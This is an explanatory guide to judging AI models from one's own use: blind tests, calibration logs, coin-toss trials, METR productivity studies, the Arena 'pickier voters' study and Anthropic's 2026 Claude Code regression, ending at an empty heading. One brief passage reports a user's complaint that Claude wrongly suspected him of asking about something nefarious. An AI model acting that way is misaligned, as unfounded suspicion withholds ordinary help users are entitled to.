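She preferred A in 23 of the 36 pairs where she chose a winner, a preference rate of 64%. The p-value is 0.13, so if she liked both models equally, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. The probability that she prefers A is 95% with a uniform prior and about 91% with the sceptical prior.

A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with her result. Hers runs from about 48% to 78%, so she may have no preference, or she may prefer A's answers more than three times out of four.

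Her rate was above the 60% she had set in her note, so she can keep saying that A writes better. But the test was easy to pass. If she liked the two models equally, A would still have won at least 22 of the 36 pairs about 12% of the time. She has some evidence that she prefers A, but not proof, so she should say "I think I prefer A."

### Whether B is more accurate

On the checkable prompts, her marks came out like this:

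| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 13 | 1 |
| **A wrong** | 4 | 2 |

She can estimate B's lead more precisely by comparing the models' results prompt by prompt than by comparing only their totals, 17 out of 20 and 14 out of 20. Some prompts are hard for both models, and a paired comparison removes much of the variation this causes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions. B's lead is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the lead would vary from one such test to another, is about 13 points without pairing and 11 with it.

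With so few prompts, it is safer to compare the results with coin tosses again. The 15 prompts on which both models were right or both were wrong don't favour either one. That leaves five disagreements, of which B won four and A won one. Five tosses can come out in 32 ways, six of which contain four or more heads. Doubling 6/32 gives a p-value of 0.38. This is McNemar's exact test, which is the sign test applied to the disagreements.

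She could not have got a significant result from five disagreements, because even if B had won all five, the p-value would have been 0.06. If B really wins 80% of disagreements, she would need about 20 of them to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The models disagreed on a quarter of her prompts, so she would need about 80 checkable prompts.

With a uniform prior, there is an 89% probability that B is right more often when the models disagree. So B is probably more accurate, but she hasn't established either that or that she prefers A. Both could be true. She also can't tell whether her taste leads her towards wrong answers, because only those five prompts gave her a choice between a right answer and a wrong one.

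### Stopping when ahead

Suppose she had checked the score after every session and stopped as soon as A had a significant lead. Each extra check would have raised the risk of finding such a lead by chance. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the overall risk of this kind of false alarm when a researcher repeatedly compares two equally good treatments, testing at the 5% level each time.

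| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

These figures come from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* and apply to measurements that follow a bell curve, but the pattern is broadly similar for other kinds of data. Someone who never stopped looking would eventually find a "significant" difference.

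The simplest remedy is to fix the number of comparisons in advance, as the grant writer did. Some newer methods allow a tester to look as often as they like, including those in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). For a preference test, one can calculate

*E* = 2ⁿ / [(*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *k*)]

after each decided comparison, where *k* is the number of wins so far. If the tester likes both models equally, the chance that *E* ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. They can therefore stop as soon as it does. Eight wins in a row would be enough.

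With this freedom, a tester needs more wins, such as 17 instead of 15 after 20 comparisons. The grant writer's 23 wins in 36 give an *E* of only 0.8. But a tester who would otherwise have planned a large test may save time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) applied related methods to surveys in which people choose between profiles of, for example, political candidates. The average saving was often more than a quarter of the planned sample.

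Bayesian probabilities can also mislead a tester who keeps checking the results and stops when they look decisive. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) finds that these probabilities remain valid in one sense when results are checked repeatedly, but can be unreliable with the default priors people often use for convenience. If most pairs of models are nearly equal, a tester who assumes a uniform prior and stops when the probability first reaches 96% will be wrong more than 4% of the time.

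### Testing many categories

If the grant writer searches her five kinds of prompt for the one where A does best, she may mistake luck for a real difference, such as A being better at letters. Two of the kinds, budgets and letters, have eight prompts each. If she liked both models equally and had no ties, a given set of eight would split 6–2 or more unevenly 29% of the time, and at least one of the two sets would do so about half the time.

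*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that this kind of flexibility can easily produce false results. In their analysis, students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard another song, with a p-value of 0.04. In their simulations, a researcher who could choose between two outcomes, add participants, adjust for gender and drop a group found a false effect 61% of the time.

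One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that five categories would each need a p-value below 0.01. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied a somewhat less strict correction to nine models' published scores on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o, but a rough calculation suggests that all three would have passed an uncorrected test. He had only the models' total scores, and a paired test of the individual answers might have confirmed some of these gaps.

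The grant writer can still look at her categories for ideas. If A seems better at letters, she should test that on new letters.

### Counting the same prompt more than once

Suppose someone has only eight prompts but collects five pairs of answers to each. If A wins all five comparisons on six prompts and loses all five on the other two, the score is 30 to 10 and the p-value appears to be 0.002. But the five comparisons on each prompt agreed completely, so the repeats added almost no information. Counting each prompt once gives the real score of 6 to 2, with a p-value of 0.29.

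Professional evaluators also make the mistake of treating related questions as independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the usual one. Reworded versions of a prompt aren't independent either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit.

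The grant writer left her ten repeated pairs out of the score, but her 40 prompts may still overlap, for example if several budgets follow the same funder's template. If so, her results are somewhat less certain than the p-values indicate.

### Reading "not significant" as "equal"

Her result for preference was not significant, but she hasn't shown that she likes the models equally, because her confidence interval includes 75% as well as 50%. Greenland and colleagues point out that a small study can miss even a large effect.

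Reporting a confidence interval can help keep readers from taking a non-significant result to mean "no effect". Lytsy and colleagues describe research in which 39% of Australian students made this mistake when shown a significance test, but only 13% did when shown a confidence interval.

To show that two models are practically equal, a tester has to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter and then rule out anything larger. If the grant writer counted any true rate between 45% and 55% as equal, she would need nearly 400 decided comparisons just to get an interval that narrow.

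### When a difference is worth switching for

How much evidence she needs depends on how much effort and money switching would take. If switching to B for budgets took neither, an 89% chance that it is more accurate would be reason enough, because she has to use one of them. She doesn't need a significant result to keep using A for letters, since she already knows how to work with it.

Someone who now uses B and had the same preferences would have to consider the time it takes to learn A. A would give them a better answer 23 times in 40 and a worse one 13 times, for a net gain of 10. If each better answer saved six minutes of editing and each worse one added six, they would save an hour for every 40 answers. If A took ten hours to learn, they would break even after 400 answers.

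For accuracy, the lead that B needs in order to repay the cost of learning it is

hours to learn B / (number of tasks × hours lost per wrong answer).

Suppose B takes ten hours to learn and the grant writer would give it 200 checkable tasks before its maker withdraws it.

| Time lost per wrong answer | Lead B needs to break even |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 percentage points |
| 1 hour | 5 percentage points |
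| 4 hours | 1.25 percentage points |

In her note, she required a lead of four answers out of 20, or 20 percentage points, before she would switch. That threshold makes sense if she loses 15 minutes to a wrong answer. B led by only three answers, so under her rule she shouldn't switch yet. She shouldn't relax the threshold now that she knows the score. But if she usually loses an hour to a wrong answer, the threshold is too high, and she should choose a lower one before she collects more evidence.

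A lower bar is also harder to test. If the models still disagree on a quarter of the tasks, a five-point lead means that B wins 60% of the disagreements. She would need about 194 disagreements to detect that reliably, which would take nearly 800 tasks, and she expects to give B only 200. When mistakes are that expensive, she would do better to look for a large benchmark of similar tasks and to add up every budget herself, whichever model wrote it.

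## How to keep and use a log of everyday work

In a log, the user predicts how each everyday use of a model will go and later writes down how it went. A log can cover work that a blind test leaves out, such as long conversations and applications that take a month. People who rely on memory instead can be badly wrong about how much a model has helped them.

### Why memory is not enough

The best evidence about memory comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They listed the tasks and estimated how long each would take, and then each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers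 expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown finding is now dated. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, in the first half of 2025, on large projects they knew very well. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time with AI, so the effect may have been small even then. But it still matters that the programmers were wrong about which way of working was faster, right after spending weeks working both with and without AI.

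They judged time fairly well in general, and their estimates correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks and found that people with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

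Later results look better for AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also been in the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers did not submit the tasks they most wanted to do with AI.

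People's own estimates are much higher. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much it increased the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Models had improved a great deal since the first study, so much of the reported gain may be real. But METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the earlier programmers had been. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

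These studies mostly compared working with AI and working without it, so they don't show how well people remember which of two models served them better. But the grant writer has a similar problem, because when she finishes a budget with A, she never sees how long it would have taken with B.

### What to write down

The log can be a spreadsheet with one row for each task and seven columns.

| Column | Example | When she fills it in |
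|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 March | Before sending the prompt |
| Task | Budget, youth club, 14 lines | Before sending the prompt |
| Model and version | A, full name from the menu, high reasoning | Before sending the prompt |
| Predicted chance of no correction | 90% | Before sending the prompt |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 5 | After reading the answer |
| Outcome | Corrected: pension costs missing | After checking the answer |
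| Minutes of rework | 12 | After checking the answer |

She has to decide what counts as a correction before she starts, as with the criteria for her blind test. She might count changing a fact or figure, adding a missing part the funder asked for, or cutting text to meet the word limit, but not swapping one good adjective for another.

She has to make the prediction before she sees the answer, so that it reflects how far she trusts the model and not how well she can spot a bad draft. The prediction should be a number, because "A will probably get this right" fits almost any outcome. If she says 90% forty times, she expects about four failures and can compare that with the actual number.

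Satisfaction has a separate column because she may like an answer that turns out to be wrong. If she rates her satisfaction before checking each answer, she can later see how pleased she was with drafts that needed correcting. High ratings for A's faulty budgets would be a sign that its manner was affecting her judgement.

The log should record minutes of rework because corrections differ in size. Twelve five-minute corrections take one hour, while ten half-hour corrections take five hours. She should count the time she spends sending further prompts and editing the work herself, but not time spent on other things. In the second METR study, some programmers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on another while they waited for the AI.

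A rating is also hard to interpret unless the task is recorded with it. *Beyond Productivity* (Arnrich, 2026) describes a study in which 21 programmers at the software company SAP kept a similar record for four days. They noted each task, how long it took, whether they used AI and how mentally demanding the work felt. The demand they reported was related to both AI use and the kind of task. They also wore wristbands that took physical measurements, but these added little to the written record, so a spreadsheet is probably enough.

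### How good her predictions were

After a few months, the grant writer has logged 40 uses of each model. Each time she used A, she gave it a 90% chance of needing no correction, and it needed none in 28 of the 40 tasks. She gave B a 60% chance each time, and it needed none in 30.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person says they are 90% sure, they are right about nine times in ten. The grant writer overrated A by 20 percentage points and underrated B by 15.

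The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far predictions were from what happened. For each task, she takes

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the predicted chance of success and *o* is 1 if the answer needed no correction and 0 if it did. The Brier score is the average over all the tasks, and a lower score is better.

When she predicted 90% for A and it succeeded, she scored (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. When it failed, she scored (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. Her average for A is therefore

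(28 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81) / 40 = 0.25.

For B, each success scores 0.16 and each failure 0.36, and the average is 0.21.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success rate | 90% | 60% |
| Actual success rate | 70% | 75% |
| Her Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Score if she had predicted the actual rate | 0.21 | 0.19 |

A person who knew nothing about A and said 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, so her predictions were no more useful than that person's, despite her experience with A.

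If she makes the same prediction *p* every time and the model's actual success rate is *r*, the Brier score equals

(*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

For A, this is 0.04 + 0.21. The 0.04 is the penalty for her overconfidence, and she could have avoided it by saying 70%. To reduce the 0.21, she would have to predict which tasks A would get right. Suppose A had a 95% chance on 20 of the tasks and a 45% chance on the other 20, which also gives 28 expected successes. If she had known these probabilities and used them as her predictions, her expected score would have been about 0.15.

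Under this formula, she also gains nothing by exaggerating, because the score is lowest when *p* equals *r*. METR used a similar rule to pay outside experts for forecasting the result of its 2025 trial. Most could earn up to $50, minus a fraction equal to the square of their error, so an error of 0.5 cost them $12.50. On average, they still predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by nearly 40%.

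A Brier score measures how accurate the predictions are, not how good the model is. Someone who correctly predicted that a useless model would fail every time would get a perfect score of zero. To compare the models, the grant writer should look at how many corrections she made. She expected to make about 4 for A and 16 for B, but made 12 for A and 10 for B.

The log is better evidence about whether she trusted A too much than about which model to choose. Luck is a poor explanation for A's result, because if A really had a 90% success rate, fewer than one in 2,000 such logs would show 12 or more corrections in 40 tasks. The evidence that B is better is much weaker, because B had only two more successes. To reliably detect a true difference of five percentage points, she would need about 1,250 tasks with each model.

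She should now lower her prediction for A to about 70%, raise the one for B to about 75%, and compare both with her results on the next 40 tasks with each. If she hasn't been checking A's drafts as carefully as B's, she should start.

### When the favourite gets the harder tasks

The grant writer chose which model to use for each of these 80 tasks. If she trusts A more, she has probably given it the harder ones, and its lower success rate may be due to the work and not the model. Suppose the tasks divided like this:

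| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 19 of 30 (63%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Easy tasks | 9 of 10 (90%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| All tasks | 28 of 40 (70%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

A would then have done better than B on both hard and easy tasks but worse overall, because three quarters of its tasks were hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If each model had done equal numbers of hard and easy tasks at these rates, A would have succeeded 77% of the time and B 67%.

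The log can also mislead her in the other direction. If she enjoys using A, she may find extra jobs for it that hardly matter, such as a newsletter that none of her charities asked for. The log would then record easy successes for A.

METR (2026) describes a related problem in measuring time saved. A software engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing four documents and the other half writing four changes to a program. AI then halves the time each program change takes, and the engineer starts writing eight a day. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in the *value* of the work lies between the two, and it can be far below the higher figure when AI makes some tasks very quick and people therefore do more of them.

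She could mark each task as hard or easy before starting and compare the models within each group. This helps only with differences in difficulty that she notices. She may mark two budgets as hard and still give A the one with the messier spreadsheet.

### Letting a coin decide

A more reliable remedy is for the grant writer to choose the model for each task by flipping a coin. Each model is then equally likely to get the hard tasks, including ones she hasn't recognized as hard. Doctors sometimes test treatments on a single patient in a similar way, called an n-of-1 trial. The result may not hold for anyone else, but she only wants to know which model works better for her.

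She first decides which tasks are eligible, choosing only jobs she has to do anyway and would be willing to give to either model. For each one, she enters the task in the log, writes a prediction for each model, and drafts her opening prompt before she tosses the coin. If she tossed it earlier, she might write a fuller prompt for A, or see tails and decide that the task wasn't eligible. She also fixes the number of tasks in advance, as she did for the blind test.

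Two programmers have run trials like this on themselves, comparing work with and without AI. Mike Judge, in *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), reports that he was a median of 21% slower with AI, though the difference could have been chance. In his account of the method, quoted in Kling's *AI and Software Productivity*, he spent six weeks estimating how long each task would take by hand, tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI, and timing himself. He calculated that he would need another four months of data to learn whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down, but he was confident that it hadn't doubled his speed.

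The other trial, *Agentic coding* (2026), covered 52 small tasks over about five months. With AI, tasks typically took 34% longer than the programmer had estimated. Without it, they took 1% longer according to the post's text, or 8% according to its table. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large 10 to 20% of the time. The programmer used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the trial is useful as an example of the method but not as evidence about current models. One person can detect a large difference this way, but a small one may take longer to find than the models remain available.

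The method fails if people withhold tasks from the coin toss, as METR found in its second study. By late 2025, between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish them if the coin ruled out AI, and one finished none of those. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier about which tasks they submitted. The study therefore lacked many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

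The grant writer risks less by tossing the coin, because she gets a capable model either way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a similar comparison, a pilot study in which people were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, so nobody could hold back a favourite task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

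But someone attached to A may still want to save the most interesting applications for it. If she does, she should still log them and mark them "withheld". If a third of her work ends up withheld, she will know that the trial covers only the other two thirds. She should also count every task under the model the coin chose. If she gives up on B halfway through a budget and finishes it with A, she should record a failure for B. Leaving the task out would make B look better than it was, because people tend to abandon tasks that are going badly.

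She sees the models' names even when she uses the coin, so her expectations can still affect her satisfaction ratings and how hard she looks for mistakes. B's average may also understate how useful B could become, since she is still learning to use it.

### Effort and privacy

At about a minute per entry, 80 entries take an hour and twenty minutes, not counting the checking she ought to do anyway. Keeping the log up is the hard part. If she skips it on busy days, she will probably leave out the hardest tasks, and if she records only what strikes her, she will end up with a list of unusually good and bad results. Someone who uses AI dozens of times a day could log just the first task of each morning and afternoon. Any rule for choosing tasks works as long as it doesn't depend on how the task went.

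The log should contain as little as possible about other people. "Budget, youth club, 14 lines" is enough to find the file again, and she doesn't need to copy in the prompt, the answer or anyone's name. She should keep the spreadsheet somewhere private and be careful about asking an AI model to analyse it, since that would send the whole record to the model's maker. The spreadsheet can do the sums, which are simple.

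Choosing between assistants by coin toss creates a further risk, because it sends some of her charities' information to a second company. Before she starts, she should check that the charities allow both assistants and find out what each company does with the text she sends. She may have to leave tasks involving personal details out of the trial.

### Errors that come to light later

An answer that seemed fine in March may turn out wrong in June, when a funder asks why the staff costs don't match the accounts. The grant writer should then change the outcome to "corrected", add the date and include the time spent fixing the error. In its first trial, METR similarly counted the time programmers spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed their work.

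Late discoveries can also make the newer entries look too good. If she used A mostly in spring and B mostly in summer, funders have had longer to find A's mistakes. She can make the comparison fairer by giving every entry the same period, perhaps 90 days, and counting only errors found within it. She should still note later ones, since a serious mistake matters whenever it is found.

Some errors will go unnoticed unless she looks for them. To estimate how many, she could pick a few entries at random from those marked as needing no correction and check them again line by line. Suppose she rechecks 7 of A's 28 successes and finds a mistake in one. At that rate, about 4 of the 28 would contain mistakes, and A's real success rate would be closer to 60% than 70%. Seven entries are far too few for a reliable estimate, but finding a mistake would be a good reason to recheck more. She should do the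 same for B, and ideally have a colleague remove the models' names first.

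## How to tell whether a model has got worse

People often complain that an AI model they used to like has "got dumber". Sometimes they are right, as users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code were in the spring of 2026. But people also seem to judge AI more strictly as it improves, so a model that hasn't changed can appear to get worse. To tell the difference, a user needs old answers to compare with new ones.

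### Five explanations

In *I used to love Claude* (July 2026), Grush complained that Claude had become harder to work with over a few weeks, misreading his intent more often and wrongly suspecting him of asking about something nefarious. At least five things could cause an impression like this.

The model may have become worse at some tasks. The developer Armin Ronacher found that GPT-6 Astra could work on its own for a very long time but wrote worse code than he was used to from earlier OpenAI models.

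The software around the model may have changed instead, including the system prompt or how long the model reasons by default.

A model may seem worse because its user is giving it harder tasks. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. A more valuable task isn't always harder, but someone who gives a model more ambitious jobs will probably see more failures.

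An apparent decline may be chance. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides on each request whether to reason before it answers, so even two turns in one conversation can differ. Runs of bad luck are also common. If a model gets 80% of someone's tasks right, they have about an 85% chance of seeing three failures in a row at some point in 300 tasks.

Finally, the user may have become harder to please.

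### The "Pickier" study

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used old votes from Arena, where people can also call two answers a tie or say that "both are bad", to test whether people's standards had risen. They kept only the votes on pairs of *frozen models*, which do not change. These were dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, and open models with fixed weights. They excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to different models at different times. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024.

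Some pairs are weaker than others, so the researchers compared each pair only with itself. In simplified form, they fitted

chance of a "both are bad" vote = *a* + *b* × (months since May 2023),

with a separate *a* for each pair and the same *b* for all of them. The result for *b* was 1.71 percentage points a month, which is a fast rise when the average share of such votes was 17.1%. The increase is also visible without a formula. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

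Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model won about two thirds of the decided votes, with no trend over the year, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. One would expect this if voters had raised their minimum standard, because a higher standard would lead them to reject both answers more often without changing which one they thought was better. If they had become careless instead, the stronger model's share should have drifted towards one half. That share did fall during 2023, when Arena had far fewer votes, so the evidence for a stable ranking starts only in December of that year.

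The models on the site improved greatly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all comparisons at the start and in 20.6% in August 2024.

### Whether something else caused the rise

Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation in ways that should have reduced the rise if the voters weren't responsible for it.

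| Other possible cause | Check | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Adjust for language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Different prompts | Use only easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
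| Changes to Arena's web page | Measure the trend only between one change and the next | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Compare each voter only with themselves | 1.90 |

The last check used 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month. Among those who judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, "both are bad" votes rose by 2.30 points a month. Newcomers' first votes were also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. They can't have learned to be stricter on Arena, so they may have brought higher expectations from using AI elsewhere. Voters were not harsher after seeing a strong model in the previous comparison, which suggests that standards rise slowly.

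The case is weakest on whether the prompts changed. The public voting records don't contain the prompts' text, so the researchers had to rely on an AI model's labels for features such as complexity. If people had learned to ask trickier questions, the labels might not show it. Prompts that many people had sent would make a better test, but they received so few votes that the estimated rise of 1.61 points could be due to chance.

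Something besides the voters also seems to have been changing. The researchers checked the answer lengths of 40 frozen models, and only eight passed their test for stability. Answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 grew by nearly 6% a month, even though its weights were fixed. Either people were asking it different things or its operators were running it differently. The rise among the stable models was about a third smaller than the main estimate but still clear.

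### Using other models to remove the drift

Anyone who followed a single frozen model on Arena would probably have concluded that it was getting worse. Of the 18 models with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. The average rise was 1.40 points a month.

For each model, Chen and colleagues then measured how the votes had changed on pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that change. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of one model's comparisons in January and 21% in May, while the share for pairs without that model rises by 5 points. Only one point of the six-point rise could then be due to the model itself. This correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

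The correction shows that the drift was common to nearly all the models, but not that stricter voters caused it. Harder prompts across the site would also have affected every model. Even comparing voters with themselves doesn't rule this out, since the same person can ask harder questions as they gain experience. Rising standards are the best explanation for most of the drift, but only if the adjustments for difficulty worked reasonably well.

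The researchers also identified voters by network address. People in one office may share an address, and a person who votes from both home and work may have two. If a lenient voter stopped voting and a strict colleague at the same address started, the records would show one voter becoming stricter.

The data end in August 2024, and Arena's voters are people who enjoy comparing AI models, so the study doesn't show how quickly ordinary users' standards are rising now. It also doesn't show whether voters wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting its flaws. Either change would make an unchanged model seem worse, so the difference hardly matters to someone wondering whether their own favourite has declined. But the study's title goes too far, because the researchers selected versions that couldn't change and so excluded the cases in which an AI product really had got dumber.

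### When the complaints were right

Claude Code, which lets Claude read, write and run programs on a user's computer, was one of those cases. Users complained throughout March and April 2026 that it had become careless and forgetful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some users said they felt "gaslit".

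Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April, traces the reported problems to three changes. None altered the models' weights or affected developers who used the models directly through the API.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests, with no figure |
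| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No figure |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models |

Anthropic made the first change on purpose. Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so the company lowered the default effort from high to medium. It announced this in the program and let people switch back, but most stayed on medium. One user wrote on the forum Hacker News that he hadn't known about the change until the quality "nosedived", and that he lost about a day of work as a result.

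The second was a mistake. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning, which records why it made each decision. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude continued its work without a record of why it had started. Anthropic calls these resumed sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

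The third change was a system prompt instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no problem. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed the 3% drop.

That figure covers only the last of the three changes and comes from a single test, so it doesn't measure the whole decline. Larger figures from outside are hard to interpret. The head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality by tracking defects, security issues and how many tasks Claude completed, but Nolan doesn't explain how the team combined these into one figure. Nolan also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1,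 but a one-point difference is hardly evidence of a sudden decline.

The dates also leave some complaints unexplained. None of the three faults was active between 10 and 16 April, or after 20 April, when some users were still unhappy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions a user who found that the system prompt still contained the instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed them. Others may have been reacting to chance variation, or watching for faults more closely than before.

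### What the GitHub analysis got right

The most detailed complaint appeared in early April on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked it to Stella Laurenzo, the chip maker's senior director of AI. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a programmer's account of the affair, Laurenzo filed the complaint and Ben Vanik analysed the data. Vanik used his own records, which covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions by Claude, and had Claude write up the results as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

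The analysis correctly found that Claude was behaving differently. In early February, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit it made, but by mid-March it read only 2.0. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%. The suspected loss of reasoning was also real. Anthropic later confirmed that it had reduced the default effort and had accidentally discarded reasoning.

Anthropic's three changes can't explain the whole decline. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change. InfoQ therefore overstates the match when it says that the symptoms align closely with the three causes. On 9 February Anthropic began letting the model decide how long to reason, which may explain the early fall.

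Vanik's work had changed too. In February he ran one to three sessions at once, and in March he ran five, ten or more, across more projects. Judging from his figures, the early period also contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the two weeks from 8 March, so a few unusually careful jobs could have raised the early average.

Other inferences in the analysis are weaker:

- **Hidden reasoning.** The analysis linked the decline to Anthropic's decision in March to stop showing Claude's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this affected only the display. Outsiders can't check that, but no later evidence contradicts it.
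- **Time of day.** Vanik tested a rumour that Claude reasoned less during American working hours. After 8 March it reasoned *more* then than at off-peak times. The analysis nevertheless picked out bad hours in the early evening and suggested that Anthropic was rationing computing power, which is the kind of pattern people can find by searching through enough categories.
- **Cost.** The estimated cost of Vanik's use rose 122-fold between February and March, and the analysis blamed much of this on Claude's mistakes. But it counted only 1,498 requests to the model in February for 5,608 prompts. Every prompt needs at least one request, so the February records are almost certainly incomplete.

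Cherny's explanation changed as well. He first pointed to the February change and the lower default effort. Then he read five sessions from someone who had already set the effort to high, and reported that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. He suggested turning off the feature that let Claude decide how long to reason. One user said this helped enormously, while another still got poor results. Anthropic's final account doesn't list that feature as a cause, and *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the bug may have produced the same symptoms. Users noticed the problem well before anyone, including Anthropic, could identify its cause.

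### Saving answers before there is a problem

A user can best prepare for a decline while the model still seems good, by choosing about 20 prompts from ordinary work, running each one several times in new chats, and saving every answer with the date, the exact model name and the settings. If they kept only the answers they liked, almost any later answer would look worse, because a model's best answers are partly luck.

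The prompts should also reflect how the person works. Tests run only in new chats would not have revealed the Claude Code bug, which appeared only when someone returned to a session after an hour. Someone who often returns to sessions this way should include a task with a long break in the middle. People who normally use the default settings should keep them for the test. A tester who always set the effort to high would not have noticed when Anthropic lowered the default.

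It helps to save a second set of answers from the same model through the API. The two sets will differ from the start because the assistant adds its own system prompt and tools, so the later check is whether the difference has grown.

Version changes belong in the log, along with the date the user first suspected a decline, preferably written down before they read other people's complaints. Anthropic publishes a dated list of changes to Claude Code. One change listed in November 2026 moved some people who had chosen Claude Fable 5.1 to a newer model, with a command for switching back. But such lists may not include every new line in a system prompt.

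### Testing a suspected decline

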